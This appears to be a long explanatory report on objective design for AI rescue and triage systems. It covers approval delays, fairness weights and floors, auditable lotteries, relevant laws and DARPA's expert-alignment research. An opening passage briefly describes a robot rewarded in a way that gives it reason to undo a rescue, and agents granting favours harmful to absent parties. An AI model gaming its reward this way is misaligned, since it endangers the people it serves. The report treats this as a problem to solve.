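Rewarding the robot only if the casualty is still safe at the end removes its reason to undo the rescue. But in the cellar example, this makes staying out the best choice, which scores 0 points, while going in scores −10. The designer also has to stop the penalty from counting improvements in a person's condition. The harm formula used by Richens and colleagues already excludes them, because it counts only losses.

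Researchers are still looking for a good weight. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on Turner's penalty but adjusts the weight while the system runs. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that did favours for one team at the possible expense of an absent team. A penalty for harmful favours cut the harm rate in trap cases from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. Telling the agents what their earlier actions had broken seemed instead to help them keep granting favours, but in safer ways. A rescue team could try this by telling the system which of its instructions had led to an injury or a delay.

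### What it costs to wait for approval

Requiring a human to approve each action prevents some errors and delays every correct decision. Approval is worth waiting for when

chance of an error × chance the operator catches it × loss from the error > minutes of waiting × loss per minute

Suppose the system proposes the wrong treatment one time in ten, the operator catches 80% of these errors, and each error would lower the casualty's chance of survival by 0.20. Requiring approval then raises the average chance of survival by 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.20, or 0.016, before counting the effect of the delay. The longest wait worth accepting for each casualty in the three-casualty case is shown below, assuming that a treatment slot lasts 30 minutes and the chance of survival falls steadily during it.

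| Casualty | Chance of survival lost per minute | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0067 | 2.4 minutes |
| B | 0.0100 | 1.6 minutes |
| C | 0.0017 | 9.6 minutes |

If the operator usually takes five minutes to respond, the system should act at once for A and B but ask about C, because a single approval rule for all three would be wrong for at least one of them.

These figures are sensitive to the error rate. If the system were wrong half the time, approval would save 0.08, and waiting up to eight minutes would be worthwhile even for B. The operator may also reject correct proposals, which makes approval less valuable.

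Waiting times also grow with the size of the incident. An operator who needs one minute per request is quick enough for a single robot. If ten robots send requests at once, the last approval takes ten minutes, which is too long for A, B or C. A service that tests its approval process with one robot and one casualty will miss this problem.

The system can often shorten the delay by taking useful, reversible steps while it waits. A robot can drive towards B while the operator studies the proposal, and turn back if the answer is no.

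### Asimov's clause about inaction

Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm." Without the second clause, a robot could obey the law by standing still. Winfield values the clause because it allows a robot to intervene before harm occurs, as the robot in the arena did.

However, the clause demands too much to serve as a complete rule for a rescue robot. All six plans for A, B and C allow at least one person to come to harm, so each breaks the law and the law cannot rank them. Dennis and colleagues had to add a way to compare violations. Their program adds up the bad outcomes for people under each action and picks the action with the lowest total. This total is an objective function, so designers still face all the choices that go into one.

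The two halves of the law can also conflict. Dragging C out of the way so the medic can reach B injures C, but leaving C in place allows B to come to harm. The law does not specify how much injury a rescue can justify.

The law also doesn't specify how likely a harm must be. Almost everything people do carries some risk, so a robot that had to prevent every possible harm would stop people from climbing ladders. It would also act on every warm shape, however small the chance that it was a person in danger. A decision threshold limits this, but setting one requires a judgment of how bad each kind of error would be, which the law leaves out.

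A blanket duty to prevent harm would also override what people want. Vanderelst and Winfield ranked human safety above obedience, as Asimov did, and their robot disobeyed an order to stop a person from walking into danger. Disobeying seems right when the person hasn't noticed the danger, but harder to justify when a conscious casualty refuses treatment or a firefighter orders the robot out of a building for reasons it cannot detect.

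Susan and Michael Anderson rejected Asimov's laws because the laws can conflict. They proposed four duties for medical robots: respecting patients' autonomy, preventing harm, promoting welfare and distributing resources justly. Their medication-reminder robot accepts a patient's refusal if the likely harm from missing the medicine and the benefit of taking it are both below set limits. The four duties can also conflict, so the Andersons rank them differently from case to case. Vanderelst and Winfield reply that Asimov's laws could be reordered in the same way. Under either approach, someone must still decide how much harm is enough to override a refusal.

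### Giving "wait" a price

A designer can avoid much of this trouble by including delay in the objective. The survival functions already account for the harm of delay, provided the system applies them to its own delays as well as to the queue for treatment. The system can then evaluate waiting like any other action, by its expected result.

For B, with the error rates above, acting immediately gives a survival chance of 0.90 − 0.10 × 0.20, or 0.880. Waiting one minute for the operator gives 0.886, because the operator catches most errors and the delay lowers B's chance by only 0.01. Waiting five minutes gives 0.846. If the system expects an answer within a minute, it should ask the operator. Otherwise it should act. If the medic is idle while the system waits, the calculation should also include what A and C lose.

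Even a system that counts the harm of delay correctly can wait too long if it doesn't track how long it has already waited. Suppose its estimate is always that a reply will come within the next minute. Each time it recalculates, B loses 0.01 from another minute's delay and approval is worth 0.016, so it waits. After ten minutes, B has lost 0.10 and the system is still making the same decision. Like the robot at the hole, it keeps no record of its earlier decisions. It needs either a deadline fixed when it sends the request or an estimate of the reply time that grows the longer no reply comes.

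Lost contact needs its own rule, since the operator may not know that a request exists. If a broken radio link has a 10% chance of returning each minute, the average wait is ten minutes. For B, that wait loses 0.10 to save at most 0.016. For C, the loss and the saving are almost equal. The service should decide before deployment what a robot may do when contact is lost, and operators can approve some actions in advance, such as pressing on a wound or handing over a bandage.

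The fallback also depends on what the robot can do alone. A robot that isn't allowed to touch casualties, like those in the DARPA competition, does little good by staying beside a bleeding person and storing its readings after it loses its link. It should leave a light or sound beacon if it has one, drive back to where the radio last worked, and send the casualty's position before any other data.

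## Adding fairness rules and legal limits

Even a system that counts the harm of delay correctly will leave A to die, because rescuing B and then C gives the highest expected number of survivors. A rescue service that objects to this has three options. It can give A's survival extra weight in the sum. It can rank its aims in a strict order, so that a lower aim matters only when plans tie on every higher one. Or it can leave the sum alone and add a constraint, such as a minimum chance of survival for everyone.

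| Plan | A's chance | B's chance | C's chance | Expected survivors | Lowest chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B then C | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.00 |
| B then A | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.70 | 0.10 |
| A then B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 0.30 |
| C then B | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.55 | 0.00 |
| A then C | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 0.20 |
| C then A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 1.25 | 0.10 |

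### Weights, strict orders and constraints

Suppose the designer counts A's survival w times as much as anyone else's. B then C scores 1.80 whatever w is, since A has no chance under that plan. A then B scores 1.30 + 0.30w, so it overtakes B then C once w passes 5/3, or about 1.67. B then A scores 1.60 + 0.10w and never comes first, although it looks like the natural compromise. A designer who gradually raises the weight on A will therefore see the system switch at 5/3 from not treating A at all to treating A first.

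A smoother method gives extra weight to low chances by raising each person's chance to a power below 1 before adding them up. With a power of 0.75, B then A scores highest, at 1.867, against 1.852 for A then B and 1.848 for B then C. With a power of 0.5, A then B scores highest. This method avoids singling out A, but it would be hard to explain to C's family why the service chose 0.75.

A strict order of priorities might put raising the lowest chance of survival first and increasing the number of survivors second. This selects A then B, which lowers the expected number of survivors by 0.20.

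The service could add a constraint requiring at least a 10% chance for everyone. Four of the six plans meet this floor. The best of them is B then A, with 0.10 fewer expected survivors than the best plan without a floor. With a floor of 11%, the best plan would be A then B. No plan meets a floor above 30%. At an incident with 30 casualties and two treatment slots, there may be no plan that meets a floor high enough to matter. The software needs an instruction for that situation, or it could return an error and send nobody. One reasonable fallback is to drop the floor and save as many people as possible.

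Rules that limit the gap between people's chances need more care than floors, because a service can meet a gap limit by making someone worse off, which never helps it meet a floor. Under A then B, C's chance is 0.40 higher than A's. If the largest allowed gap were 0.30, the service could comply by leaving C in the cold until C's chance fell to 0.60, which would help nobody.

### Reading a constraint as a price

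Over 100 incidents like this one, the 10% floor saves 10 more people in A's position and 20 fewer in C's. Maximising the lowest chance saves 30 more in A's position, but 30 fewer in B's and 20 fewer in C's. People who disagree about whether either exchange is worth making can at least argue from the same figures.

Optimisation software can often report a constraint's shadow price, which is how much the best achievable score falls when the designer tightens the constraint slightly. With only six plans, the score falls in steps. Compared with having no floor, the best score is 0.10 lower with any floor up to 10%, and 0.20 lower with any floor between 10% and 30%.

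If the service may choose between plans at random, the loss in expected survivors grows smoothly as the floor rises. Suppose it uses A then B in one incident out of three and B then C in the rest. Before the draw, A has a 0.10 chance of survival, B has 0.80 and C about 0.83, for 1.73 expected survivors. This meets the floor with more expected survivors than B then A. Each extra percentage point for A takes 1.67 points from B and C together, so the total falls by two thirds of a point.

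That figure of 1.67 is also the weight at which A then B overtook B then C. If random choice is allowed, a service that sets a floor of 10% or 20% therefore acts as if A's survival counted 1.67 times as much as B's or C's. Anyone who would not choose that weight explicitly has a reason to reconsider the floor.

The random method meets the floor only before the draw, though. Once the draw selects B then C, A's chance is zero. The rule should specify whether the floor applies before or after the draw. If it applies after, B then A is the way to give A a 10% chance at every incident with the smallest loss.

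### When tiny differences decide

Suppose A were in even worse condition, with a 0.02 chance of survival if treated first and 0.01 if treated second. The strict order that puts the lowest chance first would still select A then B. B's chance of survival would fall by 0.30 and C's by 0.20 to raise A's by 0.02, so the combined loss would be 25 times the gain. If the system instead gave A a weight of 2, it would still choose B then C.

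Strict orders always allow such results, because any difference in the higher aim, even one smaller than the error in the estimates, outweighs everything below it. If a service puts expected survivors first and fairness second, fairness will rarely affect the choice, because two plans' estimates almost never tie exactly.

Treating small differences as ties helps, but it can make the rankings circular. Suppose the software compares plans in pairs, counts a difference of up to 0.10 expected survivors as a tie, and settles ties in favour of the plan with the higher minimum chance of survival. The tie rule ranks "B then A" above "B then C", and "A then B" above "B then A". But "B then C" ranks above "A then B", because it has 0.20 more expected survivors, too many for a tie. The winner therefore depends on the order in which the software compares the plans.

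Comparing every plan with the best one, as the earlier tie rule did, avoids this circle. Only "B then C" and "B then A" now count as tied, and the software selects "B then A" because its lowest chance is higher. The service has replaced its strict order with a constraint on how many lives it will give up for fairness.

### A lottery that others can check

Some services will want to draw lots between nearly equal plans, or to use the one-in-three mixture above. The draw itself needs only a line of code, but the people who lose it will want evidence that nobody fixed the result. A service could provide it in four steps:

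1. Before any incident, the service publishes the rules for entering the draw and the odds. It also publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of a secret random number, which doesn't reveal the number but lets anyone check it later.
2. At the incident, the software combines the secret number with a reference number from the dispatch centre and a counter. The result determines the plan.
3. The software records the survival estimates, the plans in the draw, the odds and the result before anyone acts on it.
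4. Afterwards, the service gives the secret number to an auditor, who reruns the draws. The service then starts using a new number.

The counter stops someone from quietly drawing again until a favoured casualty wins, since the auditor would notice the missing counter numbers. None of this needs a radio link at the scene if the robot already has the secret number and the incident reference.

An auditor can also check the odds by counting results. If the outcome "A then B" has a one-in-three chance, it should come up about 100 times in 300 draws. The count should fall between 84 and 116 in about 95% of such sets, so a count of 130 would need an explanation.

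These checks can't show whether the software wrongly left a casualty out of the draw. To find that out, the auditor needs the record of everyone the drones found and the reasons for excluding anyone. The service also has to keep to the result of the draw, or the medic could turn back and forth between casualties, as Winfield's robot did at the hole.

### Two studies of ventilator rationing

During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers tested rationing rules on the records of patients who had received care. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System* (Riviello et al., 2022) studied 498 intensive-care patients at six Boston-area hospitals. The scoring system combined the severity of acute illness with chronic illness and life expectancy. It placed 15.2% of Black patients in the lowest-priority group, compared with 8.1% of other patients.

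The researchers then simulated a shortage of ventilators. When only the highest-priority group received them, the excess death rate was 43.9% among Black patients (18 of 41) and 28.6% among all other patients (58 of 203). When the intermediate group also received them, the rates fell to 4.9% and 3.0%. A random lottery led to more excess deaths than the scoring system did.

These figures are uncertain because the simulation included only 41 Black patients (p = 0.05 for the larger gap). But they suggest that a test under a mild shortage could miss a disparity that appears under a severe one. They also show why a lottery has a serious drawback as a remedy, since it ignores useful information about who is likely to survive along with whatever is wrong with the score.

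Part of the disparity may come from errors in prediction. The Boston score relied on SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), a common measure of how severe a patient's organ failure is. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality by Race* that SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients compared with white patients. One likely reason is that SOFA includes creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function. Chronic kidney disease raises creatinine and is more common among Black Americans, so a long-standing condition can look like sudden organ failure.

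Switching from B then C to B then A saves fewer lives because the estimates are correct and A has less to gain. But if a score makes one group look sicker than it is, correcting the score can both reduce the disparity and save more people. A designer should look for such errors before adding a weight, because a weight that makes up for a bad estimate will be wrong as soon as someone improves the estimate.

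### Urgent medical reasons in war

The law already sets part of the objective. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects wounded and sick soldiers and remains in force, permits treating one patient before another only for urgent medical reasons. Nationality is not a permitted reason, according to a summary of the rule by the ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes these conventions. Whichever side holds the wounded must also care for them as fully as practicable and with the least possible delay.

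The priority rule limits what the objective may count. Suppose C is an enemy soldier and the designer adds up only A's and B's chances. Treating B then A would score 1.00 and treating B then C only 0.90, so the system would leave C untreated because of nationality. The duty to provide care also makes it unlawful to leave C off the list.

The rule conflicts with "reverse triage", because a soldier's usefulness in combat is not a medical reason. It is less clear whether an army may treat a wounded medic early so that the medic can save others, since that reason is at least partly medical.

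"Urgent" does not settle the order of treatment either. A goes first if it means closest to death, but B goes first if it means losing the most by waiting, since B loses 0.30 from a delay of one slot, while A loses 0.20 and C loses 0.05. So the Convention excludes certain reasons for priority but leaves the designer to choose a formula based on medical reasons.

### The German statute and the court that struck it down

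Germany wrote a triage criterion into law. As the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) explains, section 5c of the Protection Against Infection Act applied when a communicable disease contributed to a shortage of intensive care. Doctors could allocate treatment only by a patient's current and short-term probability of survival, and could not consider disability, age or frailty. Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care generally had to examine the patients independently and agree. The statute also forbade taking treatment away from one patient to give it to another.

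Parliament added the section in December 2022 because the Federal Constitutional Court had ruled a year earlier that the legislature must protect disabled people when intensive care runs short. According to the Deutscher Behindertenrat, a council of German disability organisations, 14 doctors then challenged it with support from the doctors' union Marburger Bund.

The court published its decision on 4 November 2025. It found that section 5c restricted doctors' freedom to practise their profession and that the federal parliament had no power to pass it, because regulating triage falls to the states. According to the Behindertenrat, the court reasoned that the section dealt with the consequences of a pandemic and did not help to fight one. Two of the eight judges dissented. *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the official notice in the Bundesgesetzblatt, declares the section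 void. The Library of Congress says this applies retroactively.

The court ruled only on formal grounds, as Germany's federal and state disability commissioners pointed out in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), so the decision didn't settle whether the criteria were lawful. The commissioners urged the states to agree on uniform rules. The duty to protect disabled people still stands, and the states may pass similar laws. So a designer can no longer rely on section 5c, but shouldn't treat its repeal as permission to count disability against a patient.

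While it applied, the section acted as a constraint. It allowed only short-term survival to count, so it would have ruled out counting life-years, which favoured A then C. But a programmer who copied its criterion into a rescue robot could make a serious mistake by ranking A, B and C by their chance of survival with immediate treatment. That ranking puts C first at 0.95 and B second at 0.90. Treating C then B gives 1.55 expected survivors, 0.25 fewer than the best plan.

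The criterion makes more sense in intensive care, where patients will usually die without the treatment, so their chance of survival with it is close to their treatment benefit. C, by contrast, has a 0.70 chance of surviving without any help.

The ban on taking treatment away can also reduce the expected number of survivors. Suppose the medic has just started on A when a drone finds B and C. If the medic may not stop, the best remaining plan is A then B, with 1.60 expected survivors. Switching immediately would raise that to nearly 1.80, minus any loss from the interruption. Under the ban, though, patients who have started treatment know that nobody will take it away.

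### Disability law in the United States

American states and hospitals write plans, called crisis standards of care, for rationing treatment when an emergency exhausts normal supplies. Federal disability law limits what these plans may contain. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 forbids disability discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, which includes most hospitals, and the Americans with Disabilities Act covers state and local governments.

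In March 2020, the civil rights office of the US health department warned that providers must not deny disabled people care because of stereotypes, assessments of quality of life or judgments about their relative worth. Alabama's older ventilator plan had listed people with severe intellectual disabilities as unlikely candidates for a ventilator. The state withdrew the plan that April after the office investigated a complaint.

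The department's 2024 rule under section 504 prohibits denying treatment on the basis of any measure that discounts the value of extending a disabled person's life. Texas and 16 other states challenged the rule in court that year, but section 504 itself is much older and doesn't depend on the rule.

For a triage system, this law mostly constrains the weights. A hospital that left C untreated because of the earlier discount for blindness would break the rule. The hospital may still consider evidence that an individual patient is unlikely to survive.

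The law can also require changes in how responders assess people. Suppose a deaf gunshot casualty breathes 30 times a minute and has a pulse of 130. They could follow a command but can't hear it, so the responder records only that they pull away from pain. Their Sacco score falls from 10 to 8 and their estimated chance of survival from 0.91 to 0.71, although their deafness is unrelated to the wound. Repeating the command with a gesture would correct the score. A robot that gives instructions only through a loudspeaker will make this error whenever a casualty could follow a command but can't hear it.

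### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies certain systems as "high-risk" and imposes duties on the companies that develop them. The list reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu includes systems that evaluate emergency calls, dispatch emergency services, prioritize dispatch or triage emergency patients. The Act exempts systems made only for military use, so a European equivalent of ATRACT would probably fall outside it.

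The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would classify software as high-risk if it listens to a call and alerts the call-taker to signs of a life-threatening emergency, even though a human makes the decision. Software that only transcribes the call and picks out keywords would not be high-risk. A system that predicts how a wildfire could spread would become high-risk if it also recommended where to send crews.

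Software for rescue drones could be high-risk or not, depending on what it does. The draft lists search, rescue and evacuation organisations among possible emergency services, so software that decides where to send their drones is probably high-risk. Software that only maps what a drone has found resembles the transcription tool, but the resemblance ends if it also colours the map pins by urgency.

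The duties don't apply yet. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The text from the Council of the EU (2026) sets these dates:

| System | Date |
|---|---|
| Emergency dispatch and patient triage on the Act's own high-risk list | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that is high-risk under EU product law, including some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
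| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Two triage programs could therefore have deadlines eight months apart if only one counts as a high-risk medical device. Other systems in use before the relevant date have to comply only if their developers later change the design significantly. A private ambulance company could keep using an old dispatch program for years without complying if its design stays the same, which discourages changes even when the program needs a better objective.

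Once the duties apply, developers will have to document their systems' objectives. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires them to describe "what the system is designed to optimise for", the relevance of its parameters, and the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them. They must also record the system's accuracy for specific groups, its foreseeable unintended outcomes, and why the performance measures are appropriate.

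For the three-casualty case, useful documentation would state that the system maximises expected survivors subject to a 10% floor, and that the floor lowers expected survivors by 0.10. It would also list the survival estimates and their sources. Annex IV doesn't clearly require developers to report the reduction in expected survivors, because its clause on trade-offs covers only technical solutions adopted to comply with the Act. A developer could fairly include that reduction among the reasons for a design choice.

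None of this sets a weight or a floor. The documentation requirement applies to the developer, who could meet it with a badly chosen objective by describing that objective accurately. Regulators can demand the documents and compare them with the system's behaviour, but casualties and their families have no general right to see them.

### People in distress at sea

Most triage law governs whom a service helps first. The law of the sea also requires ships on other business to stop and help. According to *(No) Help in Sight*, a paper on unmanned ships, Article 98 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges every country to require the masters of its ships to assist anyone found at sea in danger of being lost. A master who learns that people are in distress must go to their rescue as fast as possible, so far as this is reasonable. The duty does not apply when helping would seriously endanger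 the ship, crew or passengers, and masters must assist without discrimination.

A shipping company's software would behave differently if its designer replaced this duty to rescue with a weight on lives saved. Suppose a detour costs $60,000 and has a 1% chance of saving someone who would otherwise drown. If the objective values a life at $5 million, the expected benefit is only $50,000, so the ship sails on. Under the duty, the master can't refuse because of cost alone and must go unless the detour would seriously endanger the ship or the people aboard, or would be more than anyone could reasonably expect.

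The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, had to decide how much of this an unmanned ship should do. Its safety committee agreed in 2025 that such ships should be able to assist people in distress (Marine Link, *Autonomous Ships Must Have Search and Rescue Capabilities*, 2025). In May 2026 the committee adopted a code for autonomous ships, which took effect on 1 July. The code will remain voluntary for at least two years (IMO, 2026).

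The search and rescue chapter of the IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* keeps a human master responsible, who may work from a control centre on land. Each ship and control centre should have a plan for helping people in distress. Survivors should be able to use the rescue equipment safely with no crew present. The ship should also be able to accommodate them safely until they reach land and let them talk to the control centre.

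The code covers cargo ships, and the IMO invites governments to apply it where practicable to those under 500 gross tonnage. It excludes warships and government ships on non-commercial service, so it normally doesn't cover a coastguard's own rescue vessels. The IMO expected to draw up a framework for the trial phase in December 2026. Its *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* records a view that the quality of the rules should take priority over the 2030 target for a mandatory code. Until the code is mandatory, it only recommends equipment and procedures, while the older duty to assist is binding.

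Under that duty, a master can refuse a rescue that would seriously endanger the crew, but this exception doesn't apply to a ship with nobody aboard. The exception for danger to the ship itself remains, so the owner can still object to a rescue that would run it onto rocks. The ship may also be worse at helping, since nobody aboard can climb down to an unconscious swimmer.

An unmanned ship might also fail to notice the swimmer. Article 98 covers people a ship finds and people its master learns are in distress. If the designer raises the detection threshold to avoid false alarms, the software will report fewer people in the water and the master will have fewer occasions to help. The duty therefore needs a minimum standard for detection, such as the share of people within a stated distance that the ship must find in daylight, at night and in rough water.

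## Taking priorities from human decision-makers

The law rules out some reasons for priority, such as nationality, but leaves open how much A's small chance should count against the larger gains to B and C. A designer can try to infer this weight from the decisions of experienced medics instead of choosing it. Suppose a medic who has seen the survival table picks A then B over B then C. That choice is consistent with maximizing a weighted sum in which A's weight is at least 1.67, but also with raising the lowest chance or always treating the sickest first. The designer therefore needs to observe many choices in varied cases to distinguish these rules.

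### DARPA's In the Moment programme

In 2022 DARPA, the agency behind the triage competition, announced a programme called In the Moment for decisions on which trusted experts disagree. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) takes its idea of a fair test from medical imaging. Radiologists often draw the edge of an organ in different places, so researchers compare a program's outline with the spread of experts' outlines. If the program's outlines stay within that spread over many trials, researchers count it as comparable to a human.

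Triage decisions are harder to compare this way. The average of two outlines is still a usable outline. But if half the medics would treat A then B and the other half B then C, there is no average plan, and a compromise such as B then A may be one that none of them wants. In the Moment therefore also matches algorithms to individual medics, in four steps:

1. Researchers give a medic difficult invented scenarios and use the answers to estimate the medic's attributes, such as how strongly the medic favours saving the most lives.
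2. Engineers steer an algorithm towards the same attributes.
3. Researchers calculate an alignment score, which measures how closely the algorithm's choices match the medic's.
4. Medics look at decisions without knowing whether a human or a machine made them, and say whether they would delegate to whoever did.

Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as a human's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. That willingness is easy to measure, but the definition leaves out whether the casualties do better as a result. In DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), Matt Turek, who managed the programme, expected it to support both fully automated decisions and ones that a human could override.

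The attributes changed as the work went on, and the table combines those given in three sources. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) covers the early studies. The two later accounts are *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, an undated set of slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, and *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from Dstl, the British defence laboratory.

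| Attribute | What a medic with a high score tends to do | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | Treats several people who can survive before one critical casualty | Early US studies, British trials |
| Quality of life | Favours people likely to recover good functioning | Early US studies, British trials |
| Merit focus | Favours people who were not to blame | Later US study, British trials |
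| Affiliation focus | Favours people from the medic's own unit or a similar military background | Later US study, British trials |
| Personal safety | Avoids danger during triage | Later US study |
| Search or stay | Looks for more casualties instead of staying with the current one | Later US study |

### From answers to an alignment score

Cohn and colleagues describe a medic by a curve for each attribute, because people who usually favour saving the most lives sometimes do otherwise. They score each answer and smooth the scores into a curve that shows how often the medic leans each way. They then compare the medic's curve P with the algorithm's curve Q using a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

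D = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

D is 0 when the curves are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If a medic saves the larger group 80% of the time and the algorithm does so 20% of the time, D is about 0.28.

A low divergence doesn't guarantee that the medic and the algorithm agree about any particular patient. Suppose the medic saves the larger group in scenarios 1 to 5 and the sickest person in scenarios 6 to 10, while the algorithm does the reverse. Their curves are identical, so D is 0, but they disagree in all ten scenarios. A service that wants an algorithm to stand in for a medic should also count how often the two make the same choice in the same case.

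The curves also need a lot of data. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 questions per medic in each scenario. They asked roughly 12 per attribute in their second study, and the scenarios in their third had only six.

### Steering a language model

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) introduces 62 triage scenarios to test one way of steering language models. The scenarios cover six attributes: following protocol, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care for the current patient, moral desert and utilitarianism. The researchers labelled the options as high or low in an attribute.

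Some labels have more than one plausible reading. In one scenario, a medic with six casualties can treat three and leave three to an inexperienced colleague, or share the work on all six. The researchers label the first option risk-averse. To see why, suppose it gives three people a 0.9 chance of survival and the other three a 0.1 chance, while sharing gives everyone a 0.5 chance. The expected number of survivors is three either way, but the actual number varies less under the first option (a variance of 0.54 against 1.50). Yet a medic might share the work to give everyone the same chance, and this concern for fairness would then be recorded as a preference for risk.

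The steering uses a written prompt that defines the attribute and describes someone with a high or low level of it. The researchers ran each model five times with the level they wanted and five times with the opposite level. Each answer from the first set counted in favour of the option the model chose, and each answer from the second set counted against the option it chose.

Without steering, Llama 2 13B, a small model from 2023, picked the "high" option 49.4% of the time. With the prompt alone, it picked the right option in 79.6% of cases when the target was high and 76.1% when it was low. The repeated runs raised these figures to 83.0% and 86.4%. The same method failed on another small model, Falcon 7B, which stayed just below 50% for both targets. The "right" option was the one the researchers had labelled, so the test shows that a model can recognise their idea of fairness or desert,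 but not that it would choose as a particular medic would. Some results also rest on very few scenarios, with only three on following protocol.

Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, separate judging the options from choosing between them. The language model scores every option on every attribute, from 0 to 1, after seeing five similar examples. Ordinary code then picks the option with the smallest distance from the target:

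distance = √ Σ (option's score − target score)²

They tested this on general questions and chatbot answers, not on triage. On the chatbot answers, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters picked the right one of two responses 68.4% of the time, compared with 57.2% when a prompt steered it directly and 50% for guessing. Separating the steps also reduced the model's bias, presumably picked up in training, towards options with high scores.

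However, the distance rule can choose a triage plan that saves fewer lives. Suppose a medic's target for saving lives is 0.8, and two plans score 1.0 and 0.7 on that attribute. The code picks the plan that scores 0.7 because it is closer to the target. But a medic with a target of 0.8 may also care about other things, and would take the plan that saves more lives if the plans were otherwise equal. For such attributes, a designer should use the medic's profile to weight the scores in a sum instead of as a target to match. Adams and colleagues suggest weighted attributes as future work.

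Kitware, which employs Hu and Adams, reports in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that the first phase of In the Moment used this combination of scoring and distance for military triage. A related tool, *ALIGN* (2025), lets users choose a model and an attribute on screen. Its demonstration shows a triage system with the moral desert attribute set to high.

### Whether medics would delegate

Cohn and colleagues ran the first proper test of the link between alignment and trust, with 32 people including military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics. Alignment did not significantly predict their trust for either number of lives or quality of life.

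The researchers then changed the scenarios by adding a standard estimate of each injury's severity and showing participants the options that the decision-maker had rejected. This time, people were more willing to trust and delegate to a decision-maker who shared their priorities on the number of lives, but the results for quality of life remained weak or inconsistent. Both attributes predicted trust only after the researchers rescored the same data by comparing each person's answers with those of a larger group. The rescoring may well be an improvement, but they devised it after seeing the disappointing result, so it needed a test on new people. In its summary, Kitware reports that its algorithms received higher trust ratings in the first phase but leaves out this history.

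McVay and colleagues provide newer evidence, using four different attributes. They recruited 75 American military participants, 52 of them combat medics, and analysed results from 64. Each participant answered assessment questions, then rated decisions by three algorithms, one matched to them, one unsteered and one deliberately mismatched. Trust was higher when alignment was closer, with correlations of 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several at once. Alignment therefore accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust ratings.

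However, when participants had to choose between the matched algorithm and the unsteered one, they picked the matched one 85% of the time. The two findings are compatible because a forced choice shows which machine a medic prefers, even if the medic would rather use neither.

British researchers ran similar trials in October 2025, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. They first measured participants' attributes at a desk and in virtual reality. Participants then reviewed triage decisions by a "lead medic" and said whether they would delegate to that medic. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI, which the researchers had either matched or mismatched to them. Dstl's account, published in March 2026, gives no participant numbers or results, and Langford reported in the UK Defence Journal that the analysis was continuing.

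DARPA had planned for the second phase to move from small military units to mass-casualty events. When the phase began in April 2025, it also covered cyber security, where the attributes concern things like keeping data confidential and systems running. Algorithms in this phase have to handle several attributes that may conflict. The target for delegation rose from 60% to 85%. Kitware describes these figures on one page as how often people prefer an aligned system to an unsteered one, but on another, *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), as the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI, which would be a much bolder aim. The 85% that McVay and colleagues report is how often people preferred an aligned system to an unsteered one.

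### Learning from ethics committees

A designer could instead learn from cases that ethics committees have discussed. METHAD, a proof of concept from 2022, advises whether to go ahead with a treatment. Its developers took cases from published collections and labelled each with the recommendation in the textbook it came from. Where a textbook gave none, their own ethicists supplied the answer they thought a committee would most likely reach.

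The user enters 20 facts, such as the likely gain in life expectancy and whether the patient can make decisions. METHAD passes them through a small network with nodes for benefiting the patient, avoiding harm and respecting the patient's wishes, among others. Each node takes a weighted sum of its inputs, converts it to a number between 0 and 1 and passes it on. After several rounds the numbers settle, and the final node gives a recommendation from 0 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly for). The developers used a computer to find the weights by trying many random sets, combining the best ones and repeating the process.

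With only 69 cases, METHAD's recommendations matched the ethicists' on 92% of the cases it had trained on and 75% of those it had not. When competent patients refused a highly beneficial treatment, as some Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood, METHAD leaned too far toward recommending treatment against their will. In most of the training cases, a large benefit with few side effects had meant going ahead. The developers corrected this by adding more cases in which the patient's wishes decided the matter. They knew the right answer from ethical theory and could not have found the error from the training cases alone.

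METHAD can't rank patients A, B and C. Its developers left out justice, the principle that covers sharing scarce resources, because they found no agreed theory of justice to build in. The system assesses one patient at a time, so it would probably recommend treating all three.

### Checking public preferences against theory

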